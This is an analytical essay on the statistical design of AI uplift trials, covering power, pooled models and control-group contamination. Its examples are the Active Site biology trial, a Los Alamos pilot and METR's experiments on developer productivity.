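Letting everyone attempt every step also lets researchers measure how hard the fifth one is. If participants had to pass each step before trying the next, only about 40 of the 150 would reach the last, and about two of them would pass it. That is too few to distinguish a 5 per cent chance from no chance. The difference matters because if the fifth step were impossible, AI's help with the other four would not enable anyone to finish the task, even though the average number of completed steps would be nearly the same.

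### The Active Site trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues had this problem in a real laboratory. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 beginners, most of them undergraduates, could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, and the primary endpoint was completing all three. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

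The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. The AI arm could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The control arm could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Participants worked under pseudonyms, and two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples. Staff mixed samples from both arms before testing them. The statisticians wrote their analysis code before they learned who had used AI.

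Four people in the AI arm (5.2 per cent) and five in the control arm (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18. Active Site concludes with some confidence in its plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that there was no large effect. That is fair if "large" means nearly threefold or more, but a doubling would also worry most security officials.

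Readers can easily miss this distinction in summaries of the result. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* listed the trial among studies that found "limited evidence" of a substantial increase in capability beyond what the internet provides. The description is accurate, but on its primary endpoint the trial also provided little evidence that the effect is small.

Success at growing cells was more common, so the comparison was more informative. In the AI arm, 69 per cent of participants succeeded, against 55 per cent in the control arm (risk ratio 1.25, P = 0.059). The AI arm also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and its median successful participant needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of the AI arm and 62.5 per cent of the control arm succeeded, a statistically significant difference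 (P = 0.025).

There are two reasons for caution about that last figure. First, people chose whether to keep attending, so comparing only those who stayed loses some of the protection of randomisation, although equal numbers stayed in each arm. Second, Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without tightening the significance threshold, because they reasoned that each task reflects a different skill. With four independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent. The usual correction would require P below 0.0125, and the cell-growing result does not meet that threshold even among regular attenders.

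The team also divided the tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. The AI arm had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17 steps.) The steps are far from independent, so this is much weaker evidence than getting 21 heads in 22 coin tosses. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so a few extra people who start a task can put an arm ahead at every step. Some steps could also be completed easily without real progress. One was requesting materials. The AI arm made its first requests for DNA assembly sooner, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates.

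A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped people get further at 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task. This is reasonable evidence that AI helped somewhat with partial progress, but it doesn't show how much that help would raise the chance of finishing.

### Changes to the success criteria

The team changed several criteria during and after the trial. Few people passed the pipetting task at first, so on the second day the team added an easier standard for moving on. People who still had not met it by the tenth day could move on anyway. Before anyone submitted DNA for assessment, the team lowered the required amount to suit the equipment. After the trial ended, it cut the quantity of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original target, because participants had received too little material to realistically reach that target. The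 new target matched what the staff could achieve.

The team made each change before learning who had used AI, so it could not have chosen the changes to favour either arm. But the changes did alter what counted as success. In the AI arm, 14 people met the final standard for virus production but only ten met the intermediate milestone, which used a different measurement. The lower final target probably explains at least part of this difference. Readers therefore also need the results under the original threshold to judge whether novices could produce the quantity first considered relevant.

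### Why 153 people were too few

Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be much easier than they were. They used pilot simulations to estimate success rates and calculated that about 75 people per arm would give 90 per cent power. The experts and forecasters surveyed for a companion study also expected far more success than occurred. The table compares the planning assumptions with the results.

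| Task | Control arm: assumed | Control arm: observed | AI arm: assumed | AI arm: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The assumptions for growing cells were fairly accurate. The paper says the control arm did much better at this task than anticipated, but that is hard to reconcile with the 53 per cent in its own calculation. The other two tasks were far harder than expected. Under the assumed rates, about 45 people would have completed the core sequence, but only nine did.

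Multiplying the control arm's three observed success rates, as in the five-step example, gives an overall rate of 1.2 per cent, but the actual rate was more than five times as high. Of the nine people in the control arm who produced the virus, five completed all three core tasks, so success was concentrated in a few capable people. The team had partly allowed for this by assuming a moderate correlation between two of the tasks. Trial planners therefore cannot predict how many people will finish the whole sequence from the success rates for separate tasks alone.

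At the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6 per cent, the trial had about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12 per cent). It had 73 per cent power to detect a tripling of the odds (a rise to about 17 per cent).

Researchers can instead ask how large a trial would need to be to rule out a dangerous effect. If AI made no difference and 6.6 per cent of people succeeded in each arm, a trial would need roughly 500 people per arm to have a 90 per cent chance of excluding a doubling of the success rate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks companies to state which scores would indicate that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before testing. The standard mainly covers automated tests, but the same practice would suit uplift trials. If researchers said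 in advance that the interval's upper limit had to be below 2, a result with an upper limit of 2.62 would clearly fail to meet that standard.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals and grading the strength of evidence instead of declaring results significant or not, which would help here. It also recommends a threshold of P < 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects, because early false alarms set bad precedents in a young field. At 90 per cent power, that threshold requires about 60 per cent more participants than the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim that AI improves office work, but in an uplift trial with a fixed budget it would increase the chance of missing a real danger, which is usually more harmful than a false alarm.

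### What the pooled model can rescue

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a model to all five tasks at once. This gave them 765 pass/fail results, five for each participant, instead of 153. In simplified form, the model for person i and task j is:

log-odds of success = difficulty of task j + effect of AI on task j + skill of person i

The AI terms apply only to people in the AI arm. The model treats the five AI effects as related (partial pooling), so the estimate for a task with little data also uses data from the other tasks and moves towards the average.

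For a new task similar to the five in the trial, the model predicts a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies in this interval. (The confidence interval for the primary endpoint has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The model gives an 86 per cent probability that AI helps with such a task. For the core sequence, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

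The figure of 1.42 describes one typical task. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of three independent tasks by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9. The increase would be smaller if the same skilled people tended to succeed at every task, as they did here. Even then, an upper limit of 2.62 for one task doesn't rule out a larger effect on a long project.

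On a logarithmic scale, the model's interval for the core sequence is about half as wide as the interval from the raw counts. Narrowing the raw-count interval that much would normally take about four times as many people. The model gains precision by using the more common successes at pipetting and growing cells, and by assuming that AI's effects on different tasks are similar.

That assumption may be wrong where it matters most. The AI arm did slightly worse at assembling DNA, and the models often gave participants incorrect answers on that task. The lower success rate could be due to chance, but AI may also be less useful for that task, and pooling would then overstate its benefit. Likewise, in the five-step example, a pooled model would estimate some benefit from AI on the fifth step because AI helped with the other four.

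The data did little to settle whether AI's effects were alike across tasks. The team compared four models by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. The chosen model scored −309.0, only very slightly better than the −310.8 of an otherwise similar model that estimated each task's effect separately. Both models without a term for participants' skill scored about 54 points or more below the chosen one, so the evidence that participants differed in ability was much stronger.

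Pooling also can't correct for how participants moved through the trial. They chose which tasks to attempt, and they had to succeed at growing cells before they could try producing the virus. More people in the AI arm succeeded at growing cells, which could explain part of that arm's higher success rate at virus production. Among those who succeeded, 26 per cent in the AI arm and 21 per cent in the control arm went on to produce the virus. But that comparison isn't randomised, because AI may have changed who got that far.

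I would treat the pooled result as a reason to repeat the trial with more people.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

An earlier pilot shows how little a very small trial can settle. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no laboratory experience. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Each person had two tries at a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria.

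| Result | With AI (of 5) | Without AI (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first try | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two tries | 4 | 3 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 | 2 |

The AI group did better in every row, but about a quarter of the time luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the first row. With five people per arm, Fisher's test can reach the 5 per cent level only if at least four more people succeed with AI than without it. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

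Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot lacked power, and argue that uplift studies should prioritize description over significance tests. They want researchers to record where people get stuck, what mistakes they make and how they respond to wrong advice from the AI. They also recommend dividing a procedure into segments, so that participants who fail one can still attempt the next. These are good suggestions, and the five-step example shows how much segments can help. But companies can't learn from a description of how AI helps whether it doubles the success rate, and they need some estimate of the effect's size when they decide whether to release a model.

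Their rule of thumb for sample size is less convincing. They suggest dividing one by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure, so a very determined attacker with a 1 per cent chance of giving up calls for about 100 people in the AI arm. They reason that the trial should be able to detect successes that occur about 1 per cent of the time. But with 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63 per cent, and researchers would need about 300 people to raise it to 95 per cent. It is also unclear why the attacker's chance of giving up should equal the success rate that a trial needs to detect.

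The pilot team also wants tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a task that most of the control arm can do leaves little room for improvement. But such difficult tasks are useful only if AI makes success reasonably common. In the Active Site trial, almost nobody completed the sequence with or without AI, so its primary endpoint provided little information.

### Why repeated tasks work better in offices

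Workplace researchers can learn much more from a small group by randomising tasks instead of people. Becker and colleagues randomly decided, for each task, whether an experienced programmer could use AI. Their 16 participants did about 15 tasks each, so the researchers could compare each programmer's work with and without AI.

To see why this helps, let σₚ² be the variance in results that comes from differences between people, and σₑ² the variance between tasks done by the same person. Suppose N people do m tasks each. The variance of the estimated effect is then:

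randomising people: 4(σₚ² + σₑ²/m) / N

randomising tasks: 4σₑ² / (Nm)

The second formula has no term for differences between people because everyone works under both conditions. If the two variances are equal and m is 15, randomising tasks gives the same precision as randomising 16 times as many people. These formulas assume that AI has the same effect on everyone.

Even five participants can be enough to detect an effect when each completes several tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, and AI agents produced a statistically significant benefit. The paper warns that so small a sample is weak evidence about other researchers or fields. Adding tasks makes the estimate for those five people more precise without making them more representative.

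Randomising tasks works when finishing one does little to change how someone does the next, as when an experienced programmer fixes bugs. A beginner who grows cells with AI's help, however, learns how to grow cells and keeps that knowledge for later tasks done without AI.

Suppose each person does a task twice, once with AI and once without, in random order. Let δ be AI's immediate help, g the gain from ordinary practice, and k the extra skill that remains from having used AI the first time. The measured differences between working with and without AI are:

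AI first: δ − (g + k)

AI second: δ + g

average: δ − k/2

Randomizing the order cancels the effect of practice but not the lasting effect of the AI. If people retained everything the AI taught them, k would equal δ and the trial's estimate would be only half the true effect. The error is largest when the AI teaches well, which is also when a security official has most reason to worry.

The laboratory results suggest that people learn a good deal between attempts. In the Active Site trial, the median number of attempts needed to pass the pipetting task was five in the AI arm and eight in the control arm. At Los Alamos, a second try raised the number of people who had finished from one to three without AI, and from three to four with it. Practice and expert advice may have provided some of the help that AI had given on the first try, but with five people per arm, the change could easily be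 luck.

Gupta and colleagues found that, in at least one field, the second-day revisions and the comparison between separate groups showed significant changes in opposite directions. They interpret this as evidence that writing a plan and improving one are different abilities, but the extra day's work could also explain part of the difference.

Repeated tasks are more practical when each task is a short question at a computer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten people alternated between conditions and did many tasks each. Participants can't alternate this way on an eight-week project that teaches them the skill it is meant to measure.

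### Ways to gain power

Measuring individual steps is the cheapest remedy because it gets more information from people already in the trial. Several practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended it for complex tasks. It works best when researchers choose the steps in advance, let every participant attempt each one and leave out steps that almost anyone taking part would complete. They should also keep completion of the whole task as a separate endpoint, because progress on easy steps can hide a step that nobody can complete.

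More measurements also increase the chance of a false positive. Gupta and colleagues had experts grade each stage of a plan on several scales, then applied a correction that makes the significance threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grows. With 20 comparisons, for example, each would need P below 0.0025. Their 527 participants were also split across four fields and three groups, so each group within a field had only 35 to 49 people. A single combined score, chosen before the trial, would avoid much of the loss of power from the correction.

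Overestimating how many people would succeed did the most damage to the Active Site trial, and a larger pilot would address that mistake. A pilot of ten people is too small, because if two succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. Fifty people would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 6.6 per cent from one of 18.8 per cent, but they would need the full eight weeks, and the pilot would be a third as large as the trial. It would be worth the expense if it stopped researchers from running a trial that could not answer their question.

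Researchers could also adjust the sample size based on early results, looking only at the success rate in both arms combined so that they don't learn which arm is ahead. The Active Site trial produced nine successes instead of about 45, and that total alone showed that the sample was too small. Detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent with 90 per cent power would take about 350 people per arm, more than four times as many as the trial had.

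Adaptive designs are easiest when results arrive quickly and participants join a few at a time. Active Site randomised everyone in a single batch, and most of the information about the primary endpoint came near the end, so adapting the trial would have required recruiting a second group. Newer models would have been available by then, and researchers would have had to keep the old models for the second group or accept that the two groups had received different treatments. Researchers who also compare the arms before the trial ends need to plan those comparisons in advance, because testing at the 5 per cent level on five evenly spaced occasions raises the chance of a false positive to about 14 per cent.

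Combining separate trials spreads the cost, and it would take four or five trials of Active Site's size to reach 350 people per arm. Simply adding the Los Alamos results to Active Site's would make little sense, because the tasks, models and amount of expert help all differed. Shared sets of tasks, which practitioners proposed to Paskov and colleagues, would make later trials easier to combine. But an average pooled over several generations of models could still understate the newest model's effect. Researchers should estimate a separate effect for each generation and use data from earlier trials only to the extent that the results agree.

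Control arms look easier to combine if "without AI" means the same thing in every trial, since people without AI should perform about equally well whichever model the other arm uses. Keeping that meaning consistent is becoming harder as search engines put AI answers above ordinary results.

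## Contaminated control groups and the choice of comparison

People in a control arm may secretly use AI, or they may follow every rule and still get AI's help through a colleague or a search engine. Policing and physical separation help with both problems. But even if no AI reaches these people, the researchers may have given them an alternative that has little to do with the decision the trial should inform, and neither measure can fix that.

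### How cheating shrinks the measured effect

Suppose AI improves the average result of the people who use it by τ. If a share c of the control arm uses AI, that arm's average rises by τc. If a share n of the AI arm never uses it, the AI arm's average rises by only τ(1 − n). The intention-to-treat effect is the difference:

measured effect = τ × (1 − c − n)

In a hypothetical trial, 5 per cent of people succeed at a task without AI and 25 per cent succeed with it. Everyone in the AI arm uses the AI, but so do 15 per cent of the controls. The control arm's success rate is then 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 25, or 8 per cent. The difference between the arms falls modestly, from 20 percentage points to 17. The risk ratio falls much further, from 5 to about 3.1, because a few extra successes are a large proportional increase when the control arm has so few.

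| Controls who use AI | Control arm's success rate | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20 points | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6% | 19 points | 4.2 |
| 15% | 8% | 17 points | 3.1 |
| 30% | 11% | 14 points | 2.3 |

If a share c of the control group cheats by using AI, the measured risk ratio cannot exceed 1/c, except by chance. With 15 per cent of controls cheating, the limit is 6.7, even for a task that nobody could do without AI. Uplift researchers often report risk ratios for rare successes, so a little cheating distorts their results more than it distorts a comparison of average output in an office.

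Researchers who know c and n can reverse the dilution by dividing the measured effect by (1 − c − n). Here, 17 / 0.85 = 20 points. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. The instrument is random assignment, which changes who uses AI but should not affect results in any other way. The correction enlarges the standard error in the same proportion as the effect, so it does not restore the lost precision. In this example, the trial would need about 40% more people to keep its original power.

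The formula also assumes that cheats get as much help as the AI arm does, but a control with an ordinary chatbot may get less than someone with the newest model. Its weakest assumption is that cheats would benefit from the same AI as much, on average, as everyone else. In a control arm of 100 people, for example, 5 might succeed with or without AI, 20 only with it, and 75 in neither case. If the 15 cheats all belong to the group of 20, the control arm has 20 successes, and the difference between the arms shrinks to 5 points. If they all belong to the group of 75, the difference stays at 20 points. People presumably cheat when they are stuck, and the trial was meant to find out whether AI can help stuck people succeed.

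The corrected figure is the average effect on people who use AI when assigned to the AI arm and not otherwise. If the 15 cheats are all people who would succeed only with AI, the correction gives 5 / 0.85, or 5.9 points, which is right for the 85 who obeyed but far too low for the whole group. An employer may not mind, since most staff follow instructions. But participants who break the rules to succeed are arguably the closest thing an uplift trial has to attackers, and the correction leaves them out.

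### Access and use

In workplace experiments, people who are given the AI but ignore it often dilute the measured effect more than people in the control group who use it anyway. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that 17.9 per cent of the agents with access to an AI assistant never used it, while 6.2 per cent used it in every chat.

Microsoft's Copilot trial first had low take-up in the AI arm and later had contaminated controls. The later version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 8.5 per cent of the AI arm signed up in the first two weeks, while 0.5 per cent of the controls had access because they worked on related products. By the dilution formula, the trial could then have shown only about 8 per cent of Copilot's true effect. Two reminder emails five months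 later raised sign-ups to 42.5 per cent. Then the controls heard about AI coding tools and started asking for Copilot, and Microsoft ended the experiment early. By January 2024, 64 per cent of the former controls had tried it, against 75.6 per cent of the AI arm. A comparison at that date would have shown about 12 per cent of the effect.

Cui and colleagues dealt with contamination of the control group by giving more weight to periods when Copilot use differed more between the treatment and control groups. Their main estimate, a 26 per cent gain, is for developers who used Copilot, so a company that only offers it should expect a smaller average gain.

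Corrected estimates also depend on what counts as use. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received an AI assistant inside their email, document and meeting software. Access reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, and the corrected estimate for regular users was 3.6 hours. Regular users were those who used the assistant in at least half of the weeks. Less frequent users may have saved some time too, and the correction attributes their savings to regular users, so 3.6 hours is probably too high. More than 90 per cent of workers with access used the assistant at least once, so if one use were enough to count, the corrected figure would be only slightly above 1.3 hours.

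*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the intention-to-treat effect as the main result and the corrected estimate as a check. This suits an employer, who pays for licences even when staff don't use them, but it suits an uplift trial less well. Someone who has decided to build a weapon with AI's help will use the chatbot, so non-use in the AI arm makes the danger look smaller than it is. Uplift researchers should give both figures equal prominence.

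### Keeping the arms apart

Hong and colleagues took many precautions to keep AI away from the control group in their laboratory. They supplied laptops and phones, and blocked AI websites and AI answers in search results with firewalls on the devices and the network. The arms worked in separate spaces. They also blocked email and messaging, let participants read online forums but not post on them, and banned study at home.

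In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 controls reported occasionally using AI, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusion. Even if all four had received AI's full benefit, the measured difference would have shrunk by only about 5 per cent. Contamination also cannot explain why slightly fewer people finished the core sequence with AI than without it, because it pulls a risk ratio towards 1 but not past it. Some doubt remains because participants had their own phones and computers at home in the evenings for eight weeks, and the laboratory's firewalls could not stop them from asking a chatbot about the next day's work.

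Online experiments are harder to police. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. The website recorded whether participants left the page and saved a copy of their answers every minute. The team checked the answers of controls who had left the page. They found direct traces of AI, such as pieces of a chatbot conversation, for 6 per cent of the control arm and suspicious jumps in length for another 7 per cent. In the AI arm, 84 per cent used the assistant, so the arms differed in AI use by about 70 percentage points instead of 100.

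The 13 per cent is a rough estimate. A control participant who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and typed it in would escape both checks, while someone who drafted a reply in a word processor could trigger the second without using a chatbot. In the control arm, 31 per cent of participants left the page, against 19 per cent of the AI arm, who had less reason to leave. That gap of 12 points is close to the estimate and gives it some indirect support.

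Human supervisors can catch participants using their phones. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of college students, two proctors in each computer room used seating charts to record who broke the rules, and an exit survey asked which AI tools students had used. Zhang and colleagues relied more on logs of every request to the AI models on their own platform. As they acknowledge, the logs would miss a chatbot used elsewhere, and participants who wanted to cheat would surely use one outside the platform.

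Some of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested removing rule-breakers from the data. This is risky as a main analysis because, if the most determined control participants cheat, removing them leaves a weaker control arm and exaggerates uplift. It is safer to report the results with and without the rule-breakers, as Hong and colleagues did.

Practitioners also proposed an amnesty, in which participants can admit after the trial that they cheated, without penalty. An amnesty should produce more honest answers than an ordinary survey, but participants who know about it in advance have less reason to follow the rules. Researchers should probably announce it only once the work is over.

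### Paying for effort

The attackers who worry security officials are persistent, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* advises researchers to pay participants in a way that produces similar motivation, possibly with bonuses for reaching milestones. But a bonus for success rewards cheating as well as effort. Cruces and colleagues offered up to 25,000 pesos for about 20 minutes of work, which was more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage of 1,610 pesos an hour. It is not surprising that some people in the control group opened a chatbot.

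Zhang and colleagues mostly avoided creating this temptation. Most people who did the written tasks were on-site staff paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers, so the team argues that they had little or no incentive to cheat.

Participants on flat pay also had less reason to try hard. Low effort may lower scores more in the control group, because participants with AI can still hand in the chatbot's answer. In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, people who relied heavily on the assistant scored well even when they put little time and effort into the task. Flat pay could therefore exaggerate uplift on written tasks, while bonuses encourage cheating in the control group, which hides uplift. The exaggeration should be smaller in laboratory tasks, because participants must do the physical work themselves.

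A generous bonus combined with close supervision is probably the best arrangement, and it is feasible for a task that lasts an afternoon. In a two-month trial, researchers could instead threaten to withhold the bonus from anyone who cheats, but then nobody with a bonus at stake will admit to cheating.

### Leaks through colleagues and search engines

To limit contamination between colleagues, Microsoft randomised 1,130 of the 1,746 developers in its trial by team, so that teammates had the same access. Randomising by team reduces precision because teammates' results tend to be similar. If teams average m people and teammates' results have a correlation of ρ, a trial needs roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people to reach the same precision. Microsoft's teams averaged 6.2 people, so a correlation of 0.1 would mean recruiting about 50 per cent more developers.

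A trial can also measure contamination directly. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) studied a chatbot that helped patients prepare to see a doctor. Among patients without the chatbot, it compared those whose doctors also treated chatbot users with those whose doctors did not. If doctors had changed their habits after meeting chatbot users, the two groups' results should have differed, but they did not differ significantly. This is only moderately reassuring, because doctors who talk to one another could have spread new habits to both groups.

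Without randomisation, it is harder to isolate AI's indirect effects on the comparison group. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compared researchers who used AI for writing with those who did not, then repeated the analysis excluding non-users who had ever co-authored with an AI user. This removed people who might have benefited indirectly, but the remaining non-users had fewer professional connections, which could itself affect productivity.

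Uplift researchers can largely avoid leaks between colleagues by recruiting strangers and keeping them apart. But if each arm has its own room, an accident in one room harms only that arm and can look like an effect of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a participant who contaminates a shared laboratory hood, a ventilated cabinet for delicate work, and spoils other people's samples. Researchers could prevent this confusion by having the arms use the same rooms at different times, with careful cleaning in between.

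Contamination through search engines is harder to prevent. Zhang and colleagues told their controls to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. But people also use AI to write web pages, and a control who reads one gets some of AI's help without breaking any rule, even behind a firewall that blocks chatbots.

Participants may also find test answers online. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, some participants found questions from two public tests posted in full on the web. The team stopped collecting data on one test early and asked participants not to look up the answers to the other. Answers available online narrow the gap between the arms, because controls can copy correct ones without using AI.

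### What the controls should have instead

Even if everyone in the control group follows the rules, a trial's designers still have to decide what "without AI" should mean. Suppose 5 per cent of beginners succeed at a task with only the internet, 20 per cent succeed with the best model they can download for free, and 25 per cent succeed with a company's new model. The new model multiplies success by 5 compared with the internet but by only 1.25 compared with the free model, and the two figures are useful for different decisions.

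| What the controls have | Decision the trial informs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The internet, with AI blocked | Whether society needs new defences because AI has made a dangerous task easier | Fewer and fewer people work this way |
| The company's model from last year | Whether the new model needs stronger safeguards than the old one | Treats the old model's danger as acceptable |
| The best freely downloadable model | Whether withholding the new model would prevent much harm | Becomes more lenient as free models improve |
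| A human adviser | Whether to worry about attackers who lack an expert | Real attackers struggle to find a willing expert |

The reason to compare a new model with free ones is that withholding it achieves little if an attacker can get nearly the same help elsewhere. But every company can make this argument at once. If one company releases the files of a slightly more dangerous model, the next company will measure its own model against that one. So the comparison can justify a single release, but it doesn't show whether the overall level of danger is tolerable.

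Some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners gave control groups access to human experts. This comparison is relevant to Anthropic's higher risk threshold, which concerns teams that lack a rare specialist. In a related comparison by Zhang and colleagues, on three of four tests, beginners with AI outscored experts who had only the internet. That is evidence that AI can make up for missing knowledge on short questions, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can guide a beginner through a long project as well as an expert would. A trial also provides the expert, whereas an attacker has to find one, persuade them to help and trust them to keep quiet. AI could therefore increase the danger more than human experts do, even if its advice is worse.

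The background material that researchers provide can also affect the measured uplift. For one long task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants in both arms the published paper on which the task was based. The team acknowledges that this probably reduced the measured uplift, because finding the right paper is part of the work and AI might have helped with it.

### An internet without AI

Internet access without AI is becoming an artificial condition for a control group, and some programmers now refuse to work without AI even for a study. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, workers in both arms could already use ChatGPT and similar tools, so the trial measured the added benefit of building AI into office software, beyond whatever AI the staff used anyway. That is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to buy the software, since few employers need to know how their staff would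 perform without chatbots.

Anthropic has described the control condition in its trials as "2023 level online resources". *STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes this phrase and points out that parts of the internet already look quite different. Researchers can block chatbots, but they cannot easily remove everything people have written with AI since 2023. The control arm's success rate may therefore rise from one trial to the next, and measured uplift may fall even as the models improve.

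An AI-free arm is still worth keeping in uplift trials, even though few attackers would work without AI. An employer considering an upgrade can ignore the gains from earlier versions, because the company already has them. But the danger from misuse depends on how many people can now do something harmful, including everyone earlier models helped.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large rise in success rates. Suppose 2 per cent of beginners succeed at a dangerous task without AI, and each of five successive models multiplies that rate by 1.3. With the fifth model, 7.4 per cent succeed, 3.7 times the original rate. Yet a company that restricts a model only if it doubles its predecessor's success rate would release all five. One practitioner Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

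Small steps are also much harder to detect. A trial would need more than 4,000 people per arm to have a 90 per cent chance of distinguishing 5.7 from 7.4 per cent, but only a little over 300 per arm to distinguish 2 from 7.4 per cent. A company that runs a small trial comparing each new model with the last one could therefore find no significant difference five times in a row and miss the whole increase.

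Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners want standard control conditions for common settings, and want researchers to state which earlier technology the AI replaces. Standard conditions would help only if they stayed fixed. Because the web keeps changing, an old open-weight model may be a better reference, since researchers can store its files and run the same model years later. They could give one arm the internet alone, another the stored model and a third the new model. Adding a third arm of equal size raises recruitment costs by half, but it lets researchers measure the new model's uplift over both the internet alone and the stored model. A company that can afford only two arms could compare most new models with the stored one and bring back the AI-free arm every few releases.

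## Which tasks enter the trial

If a trial lets programmers bring their own work, those who dislike working without AI can leave out the tasks they would least like to do by hand, without having to cheat or quit. METR (2026) reports that this happened in the second of its two experiments with programmers, and made the result so hard to interpret that the organisation is redesigning the study.

### METR's two experiments

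*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment, which paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already contributed to. Each programmer listed bugs to fix and features to add, broke up anything likely to take more than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. The programmers reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

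The order of these steps matters. In studies that count lines of code or pull requests, programmers can appear more productive because AI writes wordier code or because they split the same work into smaller pull requests. Neither change would shorten the time recorded for a task that was already on the list.

The programmers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval: 2 to 39 per cent), although the programmers believed it had saved them time. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but the coin tosses happened to send slightly harder tasks to the AI side. The team corrected for this with the programmers' own forecasts:

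log(time taken) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The percentage change in time is then eᵝ − 1. The correction is fair because the coin toss could not influence forecasts the programmers had already made.

The tasks were real but not a fair sample of the programmers' work. One participant said they came "from the small end", and the lists left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether this made the measured slowdown larger or smaller, since short, well-defined tasks suit both AI and experts. There was moderate evidence that AI slowed people down more on kinds of task they already knew well. These programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so a list with more unfamiliar tasks would probably have produced a smaller slowdown.

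Programmers also left some tasks unfinished after random assignment, but this does not explain the slowdown. They failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it. Among programmers who finished everything, tasks still took 21 per cent longer with AI. Programmers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the task proved too hard, and told the researchers that AI access was not the reason.

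METR began the second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together did more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers used agents such as Claude Code. The design was nearly the same, but METR paid $50 an hour. METR reports that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4 per cent less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning programmers and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

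METR thinks AI had probably made programmers faster by early 2026 than they were a year before. It bases this partly on conversations with programmers and considers the measurements very weak evidence about the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

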